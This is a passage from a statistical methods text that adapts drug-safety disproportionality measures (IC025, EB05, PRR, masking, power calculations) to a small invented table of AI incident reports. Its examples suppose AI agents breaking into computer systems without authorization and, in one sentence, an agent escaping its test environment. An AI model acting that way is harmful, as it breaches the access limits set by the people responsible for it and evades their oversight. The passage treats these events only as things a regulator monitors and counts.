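The prior has the same effect as adding half an observed report and half an expected one. Another way to write the posterior mean shows how much this matters:

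(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5) = w × (O/E) + (1 − w) × 1, where w = E / (E + 0.5)

For C, w is 0.75, so the result is three-quarters of the way from 1 to the raw ratio of 3.33. In Tan and colleagues' example, w is only 0.02, so the ratio of 100 shrinks to 2.94. With an expected count of 100, w would be 0.995 and the prior would have almost no effect. Kerman points out in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that the effect of such priors is always largest, and most open to dispute, when few events have occurred.

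### The lower limit, IC025

To account for uncertainty in an IC estimate such as 1.46, analysts use IC025, the lower end of its 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the prior). They usually treat a pair as a signal if IC025 is above 0.

The exact calculation finds the value that has 2.5% of the posterior below it and takes its base-2 logarithm. pvda's *Information component*, a manual page for a package in the statistics language R, gives this method. For developer C the command is

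log2(qgamma(0.025, shape = 5.5, rate = 2))

The 2.5% point is 0.954, so IC025 is −0.07. The upper end of the IC interval is 2.45, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.95 to 5.5. Since IC025 is below 0, C and event X are not a signal on this measure.

Many published studies use an approximation that needs no gamma quantiles. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents*, for example, computed

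IC025 ≈ IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For C this is 1.46 − 1.41 − 0.16, or −0.10 if the terms aren't rounded first. The approximation leads to the same conclusion as the exact version here, but the exact version is better for a cell this close to the threshold, and it takes only one line of code.

The choice of 0.5 also prevents very small counts from raising a flag. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression of neuroleptic malignant syndrome* describes a related measure for drug interactions and explains that 0.5 gives enough shrinkage to avoid highlighting a pair on only one or two reports. The gamma quantiles confirm this for the IC, since IC025 stays below 0 with two reports however small the expected count is. Three reports can be enough to raise a flag if the expected count is below about 0.35, although the pvda page gives the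 minimum as more than three.

### From a neural network to half a report

Bate and colleagues introduced the IC in 1998 in a more complicated form, as part of a Bayesian neural network. According to Norén, the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala began using it for routine screening that year.

Tan and colleagues set out the original calculation. It estimates the probability that a report names the drug, the probability that it names the event and the probability that it names both. The IC is then

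log₂[P(both) / (P(drug) × P(event))]

If the drug and event are unrelated, the probability of both appearing in a report equals the product of their separate probabilities, and the IC is 0. Each of the three probabilities has its own prior. The prior for the joint probability is centered on no association and has about the weight of one report, twice its weight in the later version. For developer C, the other priors in the 1998 method would raise the expected count from 1.5 to 1.72. The method would then add one to both the observed and expected counts, giving a ratio of 6 / 2.72 and an IC of 1.14. The IC's lower limit, from a normal approximation, would be about −0.4.

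A normal approximation is least reliable for rare events, which matter most in signal detection. Norén's thesis proposed better intervals for these events. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate (2013) then presented the IC as a simple shrunken ratio of observed to expected counts, based on a gamma-Poisson model. Analysts can check this version by hand, which helps a regulator who may have to explain to a developer why it was flagged.

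### Why the IC and the PRR disagree about developer C

The Evans criteria flagged developer C for event X, with a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5.67, but the IC did not. Both calculations used the same 60 reports, so the disagreement must come from their assumptions. Changing the IC's assumptions one at a time shows which ones affect the result.

| Calculation | Expected count | Estimated ratio | Lower 2.5% limit | Flagged |
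|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IC | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.95 | No |
| Without the added half reports | 1.5 | 3.33 | 1.08 | Yes |
| Expected count from other developers only | 0.88 | 3.98 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Both changes | 0.88 | 5.67 | 1.84 | Yes |

Without the prior's half reports, the same Poisson model gives a lower limit of 1.08, just enough for a flag. The prior changes the result only because this limit is so close to 1, which is mainly due to how the IC calculates the expected count.

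The IC and O/E both include C's own reports in the expected count, while the PRR leaves them out. Applying the other developers' share of event X to C's nine reports gives an expected count of 0.88 instead of 1.5. Norén suggests the logarithm of an odds ratio as an alternative when one product accounts for most of the reports, because O/E then stays close to 1 however unusual that product's reports are. A single AI developer could easily account for most of the reports.

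Replacing 1.5 with 0.88 only partly solves the problem, because the gamma-Poisson model treats the expected count as known exactly. The 0.88 is based on five reports from four companies and could easily have been half or twice as large. The new lower limit of 1.38 leaves out this uncertainty and is therefore too high.

The Poisson model also makes the result more cautious. With an expected count of 1.5, it gives a 1.9% chance of five or more reports. Fisher's exact test, which keeps the row and column totals fixed, gives 0.4%. The two probabilities would be almost identical in a large database, but C and event X each account for a substantial share of the reports in this small one.

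The disagreement over C is small. Under the IC's model, the probability that C's true ratio exceeds 1 is 97.0%, just short of the 97.5% the rule requires. Tan and colleagues mention 95% as a possible cut-off for such probabilities, and C would pass it. The IC's extra skepticism makes sense for someone scanning every cell for surprises, but less so if the regulator had already decided to look at C's intrusions before seeing the counts.

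### DuMouchel's two gamma distributions

The IC's prior is the same for every database. DuMouchel's *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) proposed learning the prior from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. The method was meant for tables with millions of cells, most with a count of 0 or 1.

In such a table most drugs have nothing to do with most events, so their true ratios lie near 1. A small number of pairs have much higher ratios. A single gamma curve fits this mixture poorly, and DuMouchel used two:

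prior for λ = P × Gamma(α₁, β₁) + (1 − P) × Gamma(α₂, β₂)

One curve covers the few pairs with high ratios and the other covers the rest. The five parameters to estimate are a shape (α) and a rate (β) for each curve, and P, the fraction of pairs that belong to the first curve.

To estimate them, the analyst needs the probability of each observed count when λ itself is uncertain. Averaging the Poisson probabilities over one gamma curve gives a negative binomial distribution:

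f(O | α, β, E) = [Γ(O + α) / (Γ(α) × O!)] × [β / (β + E)]^α × [E / (β + E)]^O

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Tan and colleagues print the last two exponents in reverse order, so code based on their review needs them swapped. Each cell's probability is P × f₁ + (1 − P) × f₂, where f₁ and f₂ come from the two curves. Software then searches for the five values that maximize the product of these probabilities over all cells.

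With the prior settled, each cell gets its own posterior. Both curves are updated in the same way as for the IC, to shape α + O and rate β + E. The weight on the high-ratio curve changes too, depending on how well that curve predicted the count:

Q = P × f₁ / [P × f₁ + (1 − P) × f₂]

When a pair has far more reports than expected, most of its weight shifts to the high-ratio curve, which shrinks its ratio less. This is the main practical difference from the IC, where the amount of shrinkage depends only on the expected count.

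The EBGM is the geometric mean of the posterior for λ, calculated by averaging the logarithm of λ and then reversing the logarithm, as described in the documentation for openEBGM, an R package for this method. The EB05 is the value with 5% of the posterior below it. *No evident association between efavirenz use and suicidality was identified* (Napoli, Wood and colleagues, 2014) used a common threshold, an EB05 of at least 2. *Two decades of prescription opioid-related cardiovascular safety signals* (Ma, Berryhill and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes scientists from the US Food and Drug Administration, required only an EB05 above 1 and at least three reports. The 2014 threshold is much stricter because it requires good evidence that reporting is at least double the expected level, rather than just above it.

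The efavirenz study also shows that Bayesian measures correct for chance in small counts but not for reports that fail to reflect what happened. Two antidepressants with a known link to suicidality passed the threshold, with EB05 values of 4.48 and 2.66. The HIV drug efavirenz scored 0.80, even though a pooled analysis of four clinical trials had found about twice the risk of suicidality. The researchers, several of whom worked for Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold the drug, wrote that the low score did not rule out an association. The label had warned of suicide risk since 1998, and doctors may have avoided giving the drug to patients with a history of mental illness.

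### Fitting five parameters to 25 cells

In the invented table, DuMouchel's method would estimate five parameters from only 25 cells. By comparison, a worked example in the documentation of openEBGM (2026) fits the model to 13,441 pairs from American reports on dietary supplements and similar products.

| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ (high-ratio curve) | 3.78 | 2.30 | 0 to 8.3 |
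| β₁ (high-ratio curve) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.03 to 1.0 |
| α₂ (ordinary curve) | 3.75 | 1.00 | 1.8 to 5.7 |
| β₂ (ordinary curve) | 3.66 | 0.91 | 1.9 to 5.5 |
| P | 0.048 | 0.014 | 0.02 to 0.08 |

Even with thousands of pairs, the interval for α₁ extends down to zero, because P is only about 5% and just 650 or so of the pairs carry information about the high-ratio curve. In a table of 25 cells, 5% is about one cell, so the software would have to estimate the curve's shape and rate from one ratio, without knowing which cell it came from.

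Standard errors usually vary inversely with the square root of the number of cells, so going from 13,441 cells to 25 would multiply them by about 23 and put the standard error of α₁ above 50. This estimate is rough because cells in the AI table average 2.4 reports, while most pairs in the supplement data have only one. But to make up the difference, each AI cell would have to provide as much information as more than 500 supplement cells. The AI cells are also not independent, because once the row and column totals are fixed, 16 counts determine the remaining nine.

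C's own count would also help set the prior used to judge C. One pair barely affects the prior in a large database, but in this one C's five intrusions could be the main evidence that a high-ratio curve exists. The fit might then build that curve around C and shrink C very little, or it might set P close to zero and treat C as an ordinary cell. A small change in the counts could switch the fit from one result to the other.

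Software may not warn the analyst when the data hardly constrain the five estimates. By default, openEBGM checks that its search reaches a similar answer from at least two starting points. This guards against a failed search, but a search can succeed and still return poorly constrained values. DuMouchel's method also treats the five estimates as exact, so EB05 leaves out the uncertainty about the prior. That uncertainty matters little with millions of cells, but with 25 it could be larger than any other.

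### Setting the prior by hand

An analyst can still set the prior by hand, for example by using the supplement estimates, and apply the same updating formulas. With those estimates, the probability of five reports for developer C is 0.060 under the high-ratio curve and 0.026 under the ordinary curve. The count is therefore 2.4 times as likely under the high-ratio curve, but that curve's weight rises only from 0.048 to 0.107. The ordinary curve keeps most of the weight, and C's ratio of 3.33 shrinks to an EBGM of 1.77.

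Simpler priors use a single gamma distribution with equal shape and rate, so the prior mean is 1. Larger values of shape and rate shrink the estimated ratio more strongly toward 1.

| Prior | EBGM for C | EB05 for C | EB05 above 1 | EB05 at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.1, 0.1) | 2.88 | 1.27 | Yes | No |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.5), as in the IC | 2.50 | 1.14 | Yes | No |
| Gamma(2, 2) | 1.86 | 0.94 | No | No |
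| Two curves from the supplement data | 1.77 | 0.90 | No | No |

C does not reach the stricter threshold of 2 with any prior in the table, and even without a prior its 5% limit would be only 1.31. Under the looser rule, whether C passes depends on the prior, and 60 reports are too few to determine which prior is right. The borrowed curves are no more objective than the others, because there is no particular reason to think that harms vary among AI developers the way symptoms vary among dietary supplements.

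With the IC's prior, C passes the looser EB05 rule but fails the IC025 rule. Both rules use the same posterior, but EB05 sets the lower limit at the 5th percentile and IC025 sets it at the 2.5th, which is enough to change the result. Comparing published results from different agencies therefore requires checking which percentile each one used. The EBGM of 2.50 is also lower than the IC's ratio of 2.75, because a geometric mean is always below an ordinary mean unless all the values are equal.

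When an analyst chooses the prior instead of estimating it from the data, the EBGM is no longer empirical Bayes. It is a gamma-Poisson estimate like the IC, with a different prior and a slightly different summary of the posterior. For a table this small, the IC is the better default because its prior is public, standard and set before anyone sees the counts. The analyst can report it alongside results from one weaker and one stronger prior to show whether the flag depends on the prior.

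### Newer priors with fewer assumptions

Statisticians have since tried to do without DuMouchel's assumption that two gamma curves are enough. Tan and colleagues review several of these nonparametric methods, which let the data determine the shape of the prior:

- The Koenker-Mizera method lists many possible values of λ and estimates how much probability to put on each.
- Efron's method also uses a list of values but forces the probabilities to follow a smooth curve.
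- The general-gamma method starts with a large number of gamma curves, perhaps 100, and drives the weights of unnecessary ones toward zero.
- The hierarchical Dirichlet process allows an unlimited number of components in principle and estimates them by lengthy simulation.

Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025) released *pvEBayes*, software for the empirical Bayes versions. In the simulations their later review describes, the nonparametric methods estimated the size of true ratios better than older Bayesian models and were about as good at separating signals from non-signals.

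These methods were built for what drug statisticians call sparse tables, which have thousands of cells, most of them empty. Some cells are empty because the combination is impossible, such as an injection-site reaction to a drug taken by mouth. AI tables will have similar cells. A company that offers no autonomous agents cannot have an agent break into a computer system, so its zero count is not evidence of safety. DuMouchel's two curves do not account for impossible combinations, so Tan and colleagues recommend checking for an excess of zeros before using them. In a table of 25 cells, the analyst can mark the impossible ones by hand.

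A shortage of cells is a separate problem, and flexible priors make it worse. A prior built from two gamma curves can take only a limited range of shapes, and a method without that restriction needs more data. The Koenker-Mizera method could fit 25 cells by placing a little probability wherever an unusual count happened to fall. The hierarchical Dirichlet process in the review estimates a separate prior for each drug, so if it were applied to AI incidents, it would estimate each developer's prior from five counts. It would still produce an answer because it has its own priors for everything it estimates, but those priors would largely determine the result.

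*A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) is closer to the regulator's problem because it focuses on rare events and newer drugs. A new drug with few reports resembles an AI developer with few reports, but the drug enters a database that already holds thousands of older drugs, from which a model can estimate how much reporting ratios usually vary. AI regulators do not yet have a comparable set of earlier cases.

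## How many reports a signal needs

An analyst can work out in advance whether a table of incident reports is large enough to produce a signal. The information component (IC) is the shrunken ratio of observed to expected reports, and whether it flags a pair depends only on the observed count, O, and the expected count, E. These two counts also determine the chance of detecting a real problem. Published studies of drug databases offer less guidance, because most used databases with far more products than there are AI developers.

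### Minimum counts

Rearranging the exact formula for IC025, the lower end of the IC's 95% interval, gives the largest expected count at which O reports still put it above 0 and raise a flag. In R, the command is

qgamma(0.025, shape = O + 0.5) − 0.5

For one or two reports the result is negative, which no expected count can be, so they never raise a flag.

| Reports received (O) | Largest expected count that gives a signal | O/E at that limit |
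|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | None | – |
| 3 | 0.35 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 3.28 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.64 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 12.1 | 1.7 |

Three reports are enough for a signal only when the event is reported almost nine times as often as expected. With ten reports, slightly more than twice as often is enough.

An analyst who has a rough estimate of the expected count can use the table to look up in advance how many reports a signal would need. In the invented data, developer C has five reports of event X but would need six for a signal, because its expected count is 1.5.

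A cell's count cannot exceed its row or column total, so an event type with only two reports in the whole database cannot produce a signal for any developer, and neither can the one or two publicly known EU filings. A developer that files half of all reports cannot have an O/E above 2, so it would need at least 12 reports of an event type to produce a signal, even if no other developer had reported that type.

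The simpler ratios need a separate minimum number of reports because they have no shrinkage. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists three and five as the most common minimums and notes that analysts can change the number to suit the database. *Data Mining in Drug Safety* found 41 papers that clearly stated a threshold, and reports that minimum counts were mostly used with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio.

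A minimum count helps prevent signals caused by chance, but not those caused by publicity. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the World Health Organization's database. Up to 1998, the database held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, where 0.03 were expected. The ratio was above 30, but a single report could not produce a signal. After a fraudulent study claimed that the vaccine caused autism, the count for 1999 was 42, against an expected 0.4. That count would pass any reasonable minimum, even though the vaccine does not cause autism.

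### The chance of detecting a real problem

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real problem. Suppose a regulator receives 20 reports a year, with the same shares for C and event X as in the invented table. The expected count then grows by 0.5 a year. If C's true ratio is 3, the regulator will receive on average 1.5 reports of event X from C each year.

After one year the expected count is 0.5, and a signal takes four reports. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5 gives four or more only 6.6% of the time:

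1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5²/2 + 1.5³/6) = 0.066

The same calculation for other periods and true ratios gives the following chances of a signal, assuming one test at the end of each period.

| Years of reports | Expected count | Reports needed | True ratio 2 | True ratio 3 | True ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2% | 7% | 24% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5 | 5% | 18% | 56% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 8% | 30% | 76% |
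| 4 | 2.0 | 6 | 21% | 55% | 93% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 10 | 28% | 76% | Over 99% |

A true ratio of 3 is a serious problem, corresponding to a PRR of about 4.6 for a developer with 15% of all reports. After four years, the regulator would still have only a slightly better than even chance of detecting it.

The 55% figure also partly reflects a favorable choice of expected count. At 2.0, six reports are just enough for a signal. At 2.1, a signal would take seven, and the chance of one would fall to 44% even though the regulator had more data. Power generally rises with the expected count, but it drops each time the required number of reports goes up by one.

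To keep the chance of detection above 80% for a true ratio of 3, the expected count must reach about 4.2. Given the shares of C and event X, that takes roughly 170 reports, or more than eight years at 20 a year. Developers replace their models much faster than that, so the reports would describe several generations of products, and the true ratio would probably change over that time.

The Poisson model somewhat overstates the chance of detecting a threefold excess here. The invented table of 60 reports corresponds to the three-year row, where the model gives a 30% chance. If the calculation holds the row and column totals fixed, the chance is below 25%. A regulator with a table of this size will therefore usually miss a threefold excess.

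### False alarms across 25 cells

Scanning a whole table creates many opportunities for a false alarm by chance. For C and event X, Fisher's exact test gives the probability that C would have at least five of the ten event X reports if the event types were assigned at random among the 60 reports, with all totals unchanged. There are 14.8 billion ways to choose which nine reports belong to C, and 62.3 million of them include five or more reports of event X, so the one-sided p-value is 0.0042.

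That would be strong evidence if C and event X were the only pair the analyst had tested. A Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which raises it to 0.105 when all 25 cells are counted. That is above the conventional cutoff of 0.05, so an excess this large somewhere in the table could plausibly be due to chance.

The right multiplier depends on what the regulator planned to test. If it had decided beforehand to look only at event X, there would be five tests and the corrected p-value would be 0.021. If a whistleblower had already pointed to intrusions by C's agents, there would be one test and no correction. An analyst who chooses the multiplier after seeing the counts can pick the one that favors the answer they want, so the regulator should write down its planned tests before opening the data.

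Drug safety researchers have debated whether to correct for multiple comparisons at all. Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015), in *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, describe investigating a large number of associations at once as a common limitation of spontaneous reporting databases. A correction makes false alarms rarer but also makes real problems harder to detect, which is a serious drawback in a table that already has so little statistical power. A false alarm may take up only a few days of the regulator's time reading reports, provided the regulator does not name the developer publicly.

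The IC does not correct for the number of tests. As Fusaroli and colleagues explain, its shrinkage lowers the risk of false positives but does not formally control either the chance of at least one false alarm or the proportion of flags that are false. In very small tables, however, its threshold is strict enough that it produces few false alarms. If the 60 reports included 12 for each developer and 12 for each event type, every expected count would be 2.4, and a cell would need seven reports to produce an IC signal. With those totals fixed, chance alone would produce about 0.03 false flags per table. The Evans criteria would flag a cell with six reports and produce about 0.23 false flags per table, nearly nine times as many.

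Bonferroni's correction is often too severe because it ignores the links between cells and the fact that some cells could never reach a low p-value. Shuffling the data avoids both problems. The analyst keeps each report's developer, shuffles the event types among the reports, recalculates all 25 p-values and notes the smallest. The corrected p-value for C and event X is the proportion of 10,000 shuffles in which the smallest p-value was 0.0042 or less. It cannot be higher than 0.105, apart from random error in the shuffling, and is usually lower.

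A likelihood ratio test uses the same idea of comparing the most extreme cell with the most extreme cells that chance produces. If T is the total number of reports of the event, the ratio for one developer is

(O/E)^O × [(T − O)/(T − E)]^(T − O)

For C, the ratio is (5/1.5)⁵ × (5/8.5)⁵, or 29. If the ten event X reports fell at random among the five developers, in proportion to each developer's total reports, at least one developer would have an excess with a ratio of 29 or more about 2.5% of the time. This percentage accounts for testing five developers, but not for testing the other four event types.

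*An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance* compared the likelihood ratio test with established methods on simulated data, measuring false alarms, power and the proportion of flags that were false. The likelihood ratio test did best in almost all the simulations. Its advantage in handling many comparisons should also apply to AI reports, but no test can compensate for missing reports.

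### One report more or less

A single report can change the result for C. Each row of the table below shows the tests recalculated after one change to the original data.

| Data | a, b, c, d | Chi-square | Fisher's p | After Bonferroni | Evans criteria | IC025 above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of C's other reports recoded as event X | 6, 3, 5, 46 | 12.9 | 0.0006 | 0.015 | Flag | Flag |
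| Original | 5, 4, 5, 46 | 8.5 | 0.004 | 0.105 | Flag | No flag |
| One of C's event X reports recoded as another event | 4, 5, 5, 46 | 4.7 | 0.022 | 0.56 | Flag | No flag |
| Three of C's event X filings describe one incident | 3, 4, 5, 46 | 3.2 | 0.048 | 1 | No flag | No flag |

Recoding one report in either direction changes the p-value by a factor of five to seven. With one more report of event X, C passes every test, including the Bonferroni correction. The last row shows the most realistic threat to the signal, because a developer might file an initial notice, an update and a final report on the same intrusion. If the regulator's software counts these as three incidents, it can raise a flag that disappears once an analyst merges the reports.

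Reports that have nothing to do with C or event X can also affect whether C is flagged. If other developers filed four more reports about biased hiring software, the total would rise to 64 and C's expected count would fall from 1.5 to 1.41, just low enough for the IC to flag C. The new reports would contain no information about C's agents. Fusaroli and colleagues call this effect background dilution. Four unrelated reports are enough to cause it here, though it would take a large number in a database of millions.

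An analyst can describe this fragility by giving the number of reports whose removal would cancel the flag. For C under the Evans criteria, that number is two, because the chi-square is still 5.8 after removing one event X report but falls to 3.2 after removing two. Publishing "PRR 5.67, and two fewer reports would cancel the flag" tells readers more than publishing the ratio alone. If the number is one or two, the analyst should read the reports behind the flag closely before doing any more statistics.

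### What studies of drug databases found

In the most relevant study, *Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets*, Caster and colleagues (2020) examined how small a database can be before chance accounts for too many of its flags. They took subsets of the World Health Organization's database, including the reports from each of 131 countries and random samples of 250 to 100,000 reports, with 500 samples at each of 11 sizes. In each subset, they counted the drug-event pairs with an IC025 above 0, then shuffled the data to break every real link between drugs and events and counted again. The spuriousness rate is the second count divided by the first, which roughly estimates the share of flags that chance would produce.

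The rate was below 0.15 in all 110 countries the researchers could assess, and only seven countries exceeded 0.10, the level seen in large subsets. In random samples, even the higher rates came close to 0.10 only with at least 3,000 to 5,000 reports. The researchers also checked the pairs flagged in three countries when their databases held fewer than 10,000, 5,000 and 1,000 reports, and found that 87% to 100% of these pairs were side effects already on the label or otherwise known. The study recommends at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for other databases or subsets.

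The recommended minimum of 500 reports partly reflects limited evidence from smaller databases. Caster and colleagues left out any subset with fewer than five flagged pairs, because a ratio based on so few would be unstable. That excluded 21 countries, all with fewer than 500 reports. The study did not find that false alarms rise sharply below 500. It also did not measure how many real side effects the method missed, though the researchers expected it to miss many in smaller databases.

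Neither minimum transfers directly to AI. In a drug database, 500 reports may cover hundreds of medicines, leaving most drug-event pairs with an expected count far below one. With five developers and five event types, 500 reports would give an average expected count of 20, enough to detect moderate differences. However, the 60-report table would fail the study's entry requirement unless at least five of its 25 cells were flagged, and it is hard to see how a fifth of all cells could be exceptional. The shuffling method transfers because it needs only the table. But it detects only flags due to chance, so it would miss a flag that arises because one developer monitors its agents more closely than the others.

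The PROTECT project, a European collaboration on drug safety methods, studied how well different rules detect known side effects. *Good Signal Detection Practices* (2016) summarizes the project's five years of research in 39 recommendations. In one comparison, the researchers chose 220 products and listed their known side effects. They applied 15 flagging rules, based on five statistics, to seven databases (four from companies, one national and two international). Each month they compared the flags with the list to calculate the share of known side effects that each rule found and the share of its flags that were correct.

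No rule was best in every database, and the choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of statistic. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* therefore concludes that analysts can choose a statistic that is easy to use and explain, then set its threshold by weighing early detection against the number of flags they are able to follow up.

An AI regulator can also choose the simplest statistic, but it cannot tune the threshold without a reference list of confirmed problems. A short list would not help much. If a rule detected four of five known problems, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from 28% to 99%.

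The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) draws on PROTECT's results to recommend reducing false positives by raising the minimum number of reports instead of the minimum ratio. A higher minimum ratio could miss side effects that a medicine makes only moderately more likely. In the invented data, the PRR rule would still flag C with a minimum of five reports, but developer E, which has only five reports in all, could hardly ever meet that minimum. The guideline recommends a lower minimum for children's medicines because there are fewer reports about children, and the same reasoning would apply to small AI developers.

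PROTECT found that analyzing reports separately by age group or country improved detection in large international databases, but the European Medicines Agency warns that it may not help in small ones. Dividing 60 AI reports by year or country would leave most cells with fewer than the three reports needed for a flag.

### Reading the reports instead

European guidance treats statistical screening mainly as a tool for databases that are too large to read. The European Medicines Agency says summary statistics are useful when reports arrive too fast for staff to examine each one. Its main guideline on signals, *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), allows case review, statistics or both, depending on the size of the data set. The agency's *GVP Module IX* slides are more direct and assign individual report review to small data sets and statistical analysis to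 large databases. The agency scheduled an update of the module for the second quarter of 2026, according to its *Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2026), so analysts should check the current version.

This advice applies to AI regardless of how many products exist. One person could read 60 incident reports in a few days and learn what the counts leave out, such as whether C's five intrusions involved the same model version or the same flaw. Under the main guideline, reviewers first exclude duplicates, then count the cases that support a causal link and look for a consistent pattern across them. Three well-documented intrusions through the same flaw could justify an investigation, even though the IC would flag three reports only if the expected count were below 0.35.

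For some events, one report is enough to prompt a review. The European Medicines Agency recommends a list of "designated medical events", which medicines cause so often that any report of one deserves attention whatever the statistics show. This reasoning fits some AI incidents even better. Liver failure has many causes besides medicines, but when an AI agent escapes from its test environment, AI involvement is certain. After the first report, a regulator can start asking which safeguard failed and whether it could fail again.

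## When a few developers account for most reports

More reports would solve most of the problems with small counts, but not the problem of concentration. If one developer files most of the reports, its own record largely determines what counts as normal, whether the table holds 60 reports or 60,000. AI regulators' tables are likely to be concentrated because few companies have to report under the new laws.

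### The ceiling on observed over expected

The limit of 2 on O/E for a developer with half of all reports is one case of a general rule. If s is a developer's share of all reports and T is the number of reports of some event, then E is sT and O cannot be larger than T, so

O/E ≤ T / (sT) = 1/s

The maximum O/E does not depend on the total number of reports, so collecting more does not raise it. In the invented table, Developer A filed 24 of the 60 reports (40%), so its O/E cannot exceed 2.5.

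Concentration also shrinks ratios that are well below the ceiling. A developer's proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and its O/E are related by

O/E = PRR / (s × PRR + 1 − s)

The table below applies this formula to a PRR of 3. Its last column gives the number of reports at which the information component (IC) produces a signal if no other developer has reported the event, which is the easiest case to detect.

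| Share of all reports | Highest possible O/E | O/E when the PRR is 3 | Reports needed for an IC signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 15% | 6.7 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.15 | 87 |

If A's agents did something that no other company's agents had done, IC025 would stay below zero until the eighth report. For a developer with 60% of all reports, it would take 20 reports for IC025 to rise above zero.

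The same limit applies to events. O also cannot exceed the developer's total, so O/E is at most 1 divided by the event's share of all reports. If a law mostly captures one kind of incident, no developer's O/E for that kind could be much above 1.

### What the PRR compares a dominant developer with

The PRR has no ceiling because it leaves the developer's own reports out of the comparator, but when one developer dominates, few reports remain for comparison. Suppose one company files 800 of 1,000 reports, and an event appears in 48 of them (6%) and in four of the other companies' 200 (2%). The PRR is 3, with a 95% interval of 1.09 to 8.2. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small number of event reports in the comparator. If a small competitor filed one more report of the event, the PRR would fall to 2.4 and the interval would include 1.

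O/E in this example is only 1.15, and the IC does not flag the pair. With the same shares, flagging it would require more than 4,000 reports in total.

At that size the PRR's interval would also be narrower, but the comparator would still be the same few small companies. If they rarely check what their agents do, they will report few intrusions, and the large company will look worse by comparison. More reports would give a more precise estimate of the small companies' mix of incidents, but wouldn't make that mix a better basis for comparison.

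### Masking

A dominant reporter can also hide other developers' problems. This is called masking, and it happens when one product's many reports of an event raise the expected count for every other product. Fusaroli and colleagues give an example from the World Health Organization's database. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can cause rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle, and account for 43% of its reports. The antidepressant venlafaxine showed no signal for rhabdomyolysis until 2010. When they removed the statin reports of the condition, the signal appeared in 2003, with 14 reports against an expected 6. With the statin reports included, the expected count for that year was 23.

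Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, measure masking by the factor by which a ratio changes when the analyst deletes the suspected masker. Say the masker has m reports, of which m_X concern the event. Leaving out both the masker and the developer under assessment, the rest of the table has r reports, of which r_X concern the event. For the PRR, the masking ratio is

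(1 + m_X / r_X) / (1 + m / r)

For O/E, with N reports in the table and T of the event, it is

(1 − m / N) / (1 − m_X / T)

A masking ratio above 1 means that the masker's reports lowered the other developer's figure. The masking ratio for the reporting odds ratio (ROR) is the same as the one for the PRR, except that m and r count only reports of other events.

In the invented table, developer C filed half the reports of event X, unauthorized access by an agent, so it may be masking the others. Event X makes up 2 of B's 15 reports and 8 of the remaining 45, for a PRR of 0.75. Without C, the comparator has 3 such reports out of 36. The masking ratio is (1 + 5/3) / (1 + 9/36), or 2.13, and B's PRR rises to 1.6. B has moved from below average to above average although none of its own reports changed. (Two reports are too few for a flag in either case.)

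Size alone does not cause masking. If the largest developer's mix of incidents matched everyone else's, the masking ratio would be 1. The ratio can also fall below 1. Event X makes up only 8% of A's reports, so including A raises C's PRR from 5.0 to 5.67 and makes C look slightly worse.

In large drug databases, the overall effect of masking is modest. *Outlier removal to uncover patterns in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (Juhlin and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that finds extreme drug-event pairs and repeats the analysis without them. It produced only 3% more signals overall, but for some serious events, including heart attacks and rhabdomyolysis, it produced 25% to 50% more and found signals one to two years earlier. When Maignen and colleagues simulated about two million tables, removing masking products increased the number of PRR signals by 8.5%. Even mild masking can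 matter, as they had found earlier when they unmasked a signal for fusafungine, a throat and nose spray, with a masking ratio of just 1.04, five years before European regulators acted against the drug.

Masking is much stronger when a few products dominate an event. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of bone death in American drug reports, included 34 control drugs whose odds ratios should have been close to 1. Their median was 0.16. Two groups of drugs accounted for 58% of the cases, and deleting every report that named them raised the median to 0.38. Deleting a third group raised it to 0.44, still less than half the expected value. The first deletion multiplied the ratios of the remaining drugs by a nearly constant factor of about 2.35, so this kind of unmasking can push products over a threshold but barely changes their order.

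### Removing the dominant developer

The usual way to correct for masking is to remove the dominant product and recalculate. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *A Conceptual Approach to the Masking Effect of Measures of Disproportionality*, found that the strongest masker of an event is the drug with the most reports of it, apart from the drug under assessment, so an analyst knows which drug to remove first. Removing one product from a drug database still leaves thousands, but removing the dominant developer from an AI table could eliminate most of the reports and leave the regulator comparing a few small companies with one another.

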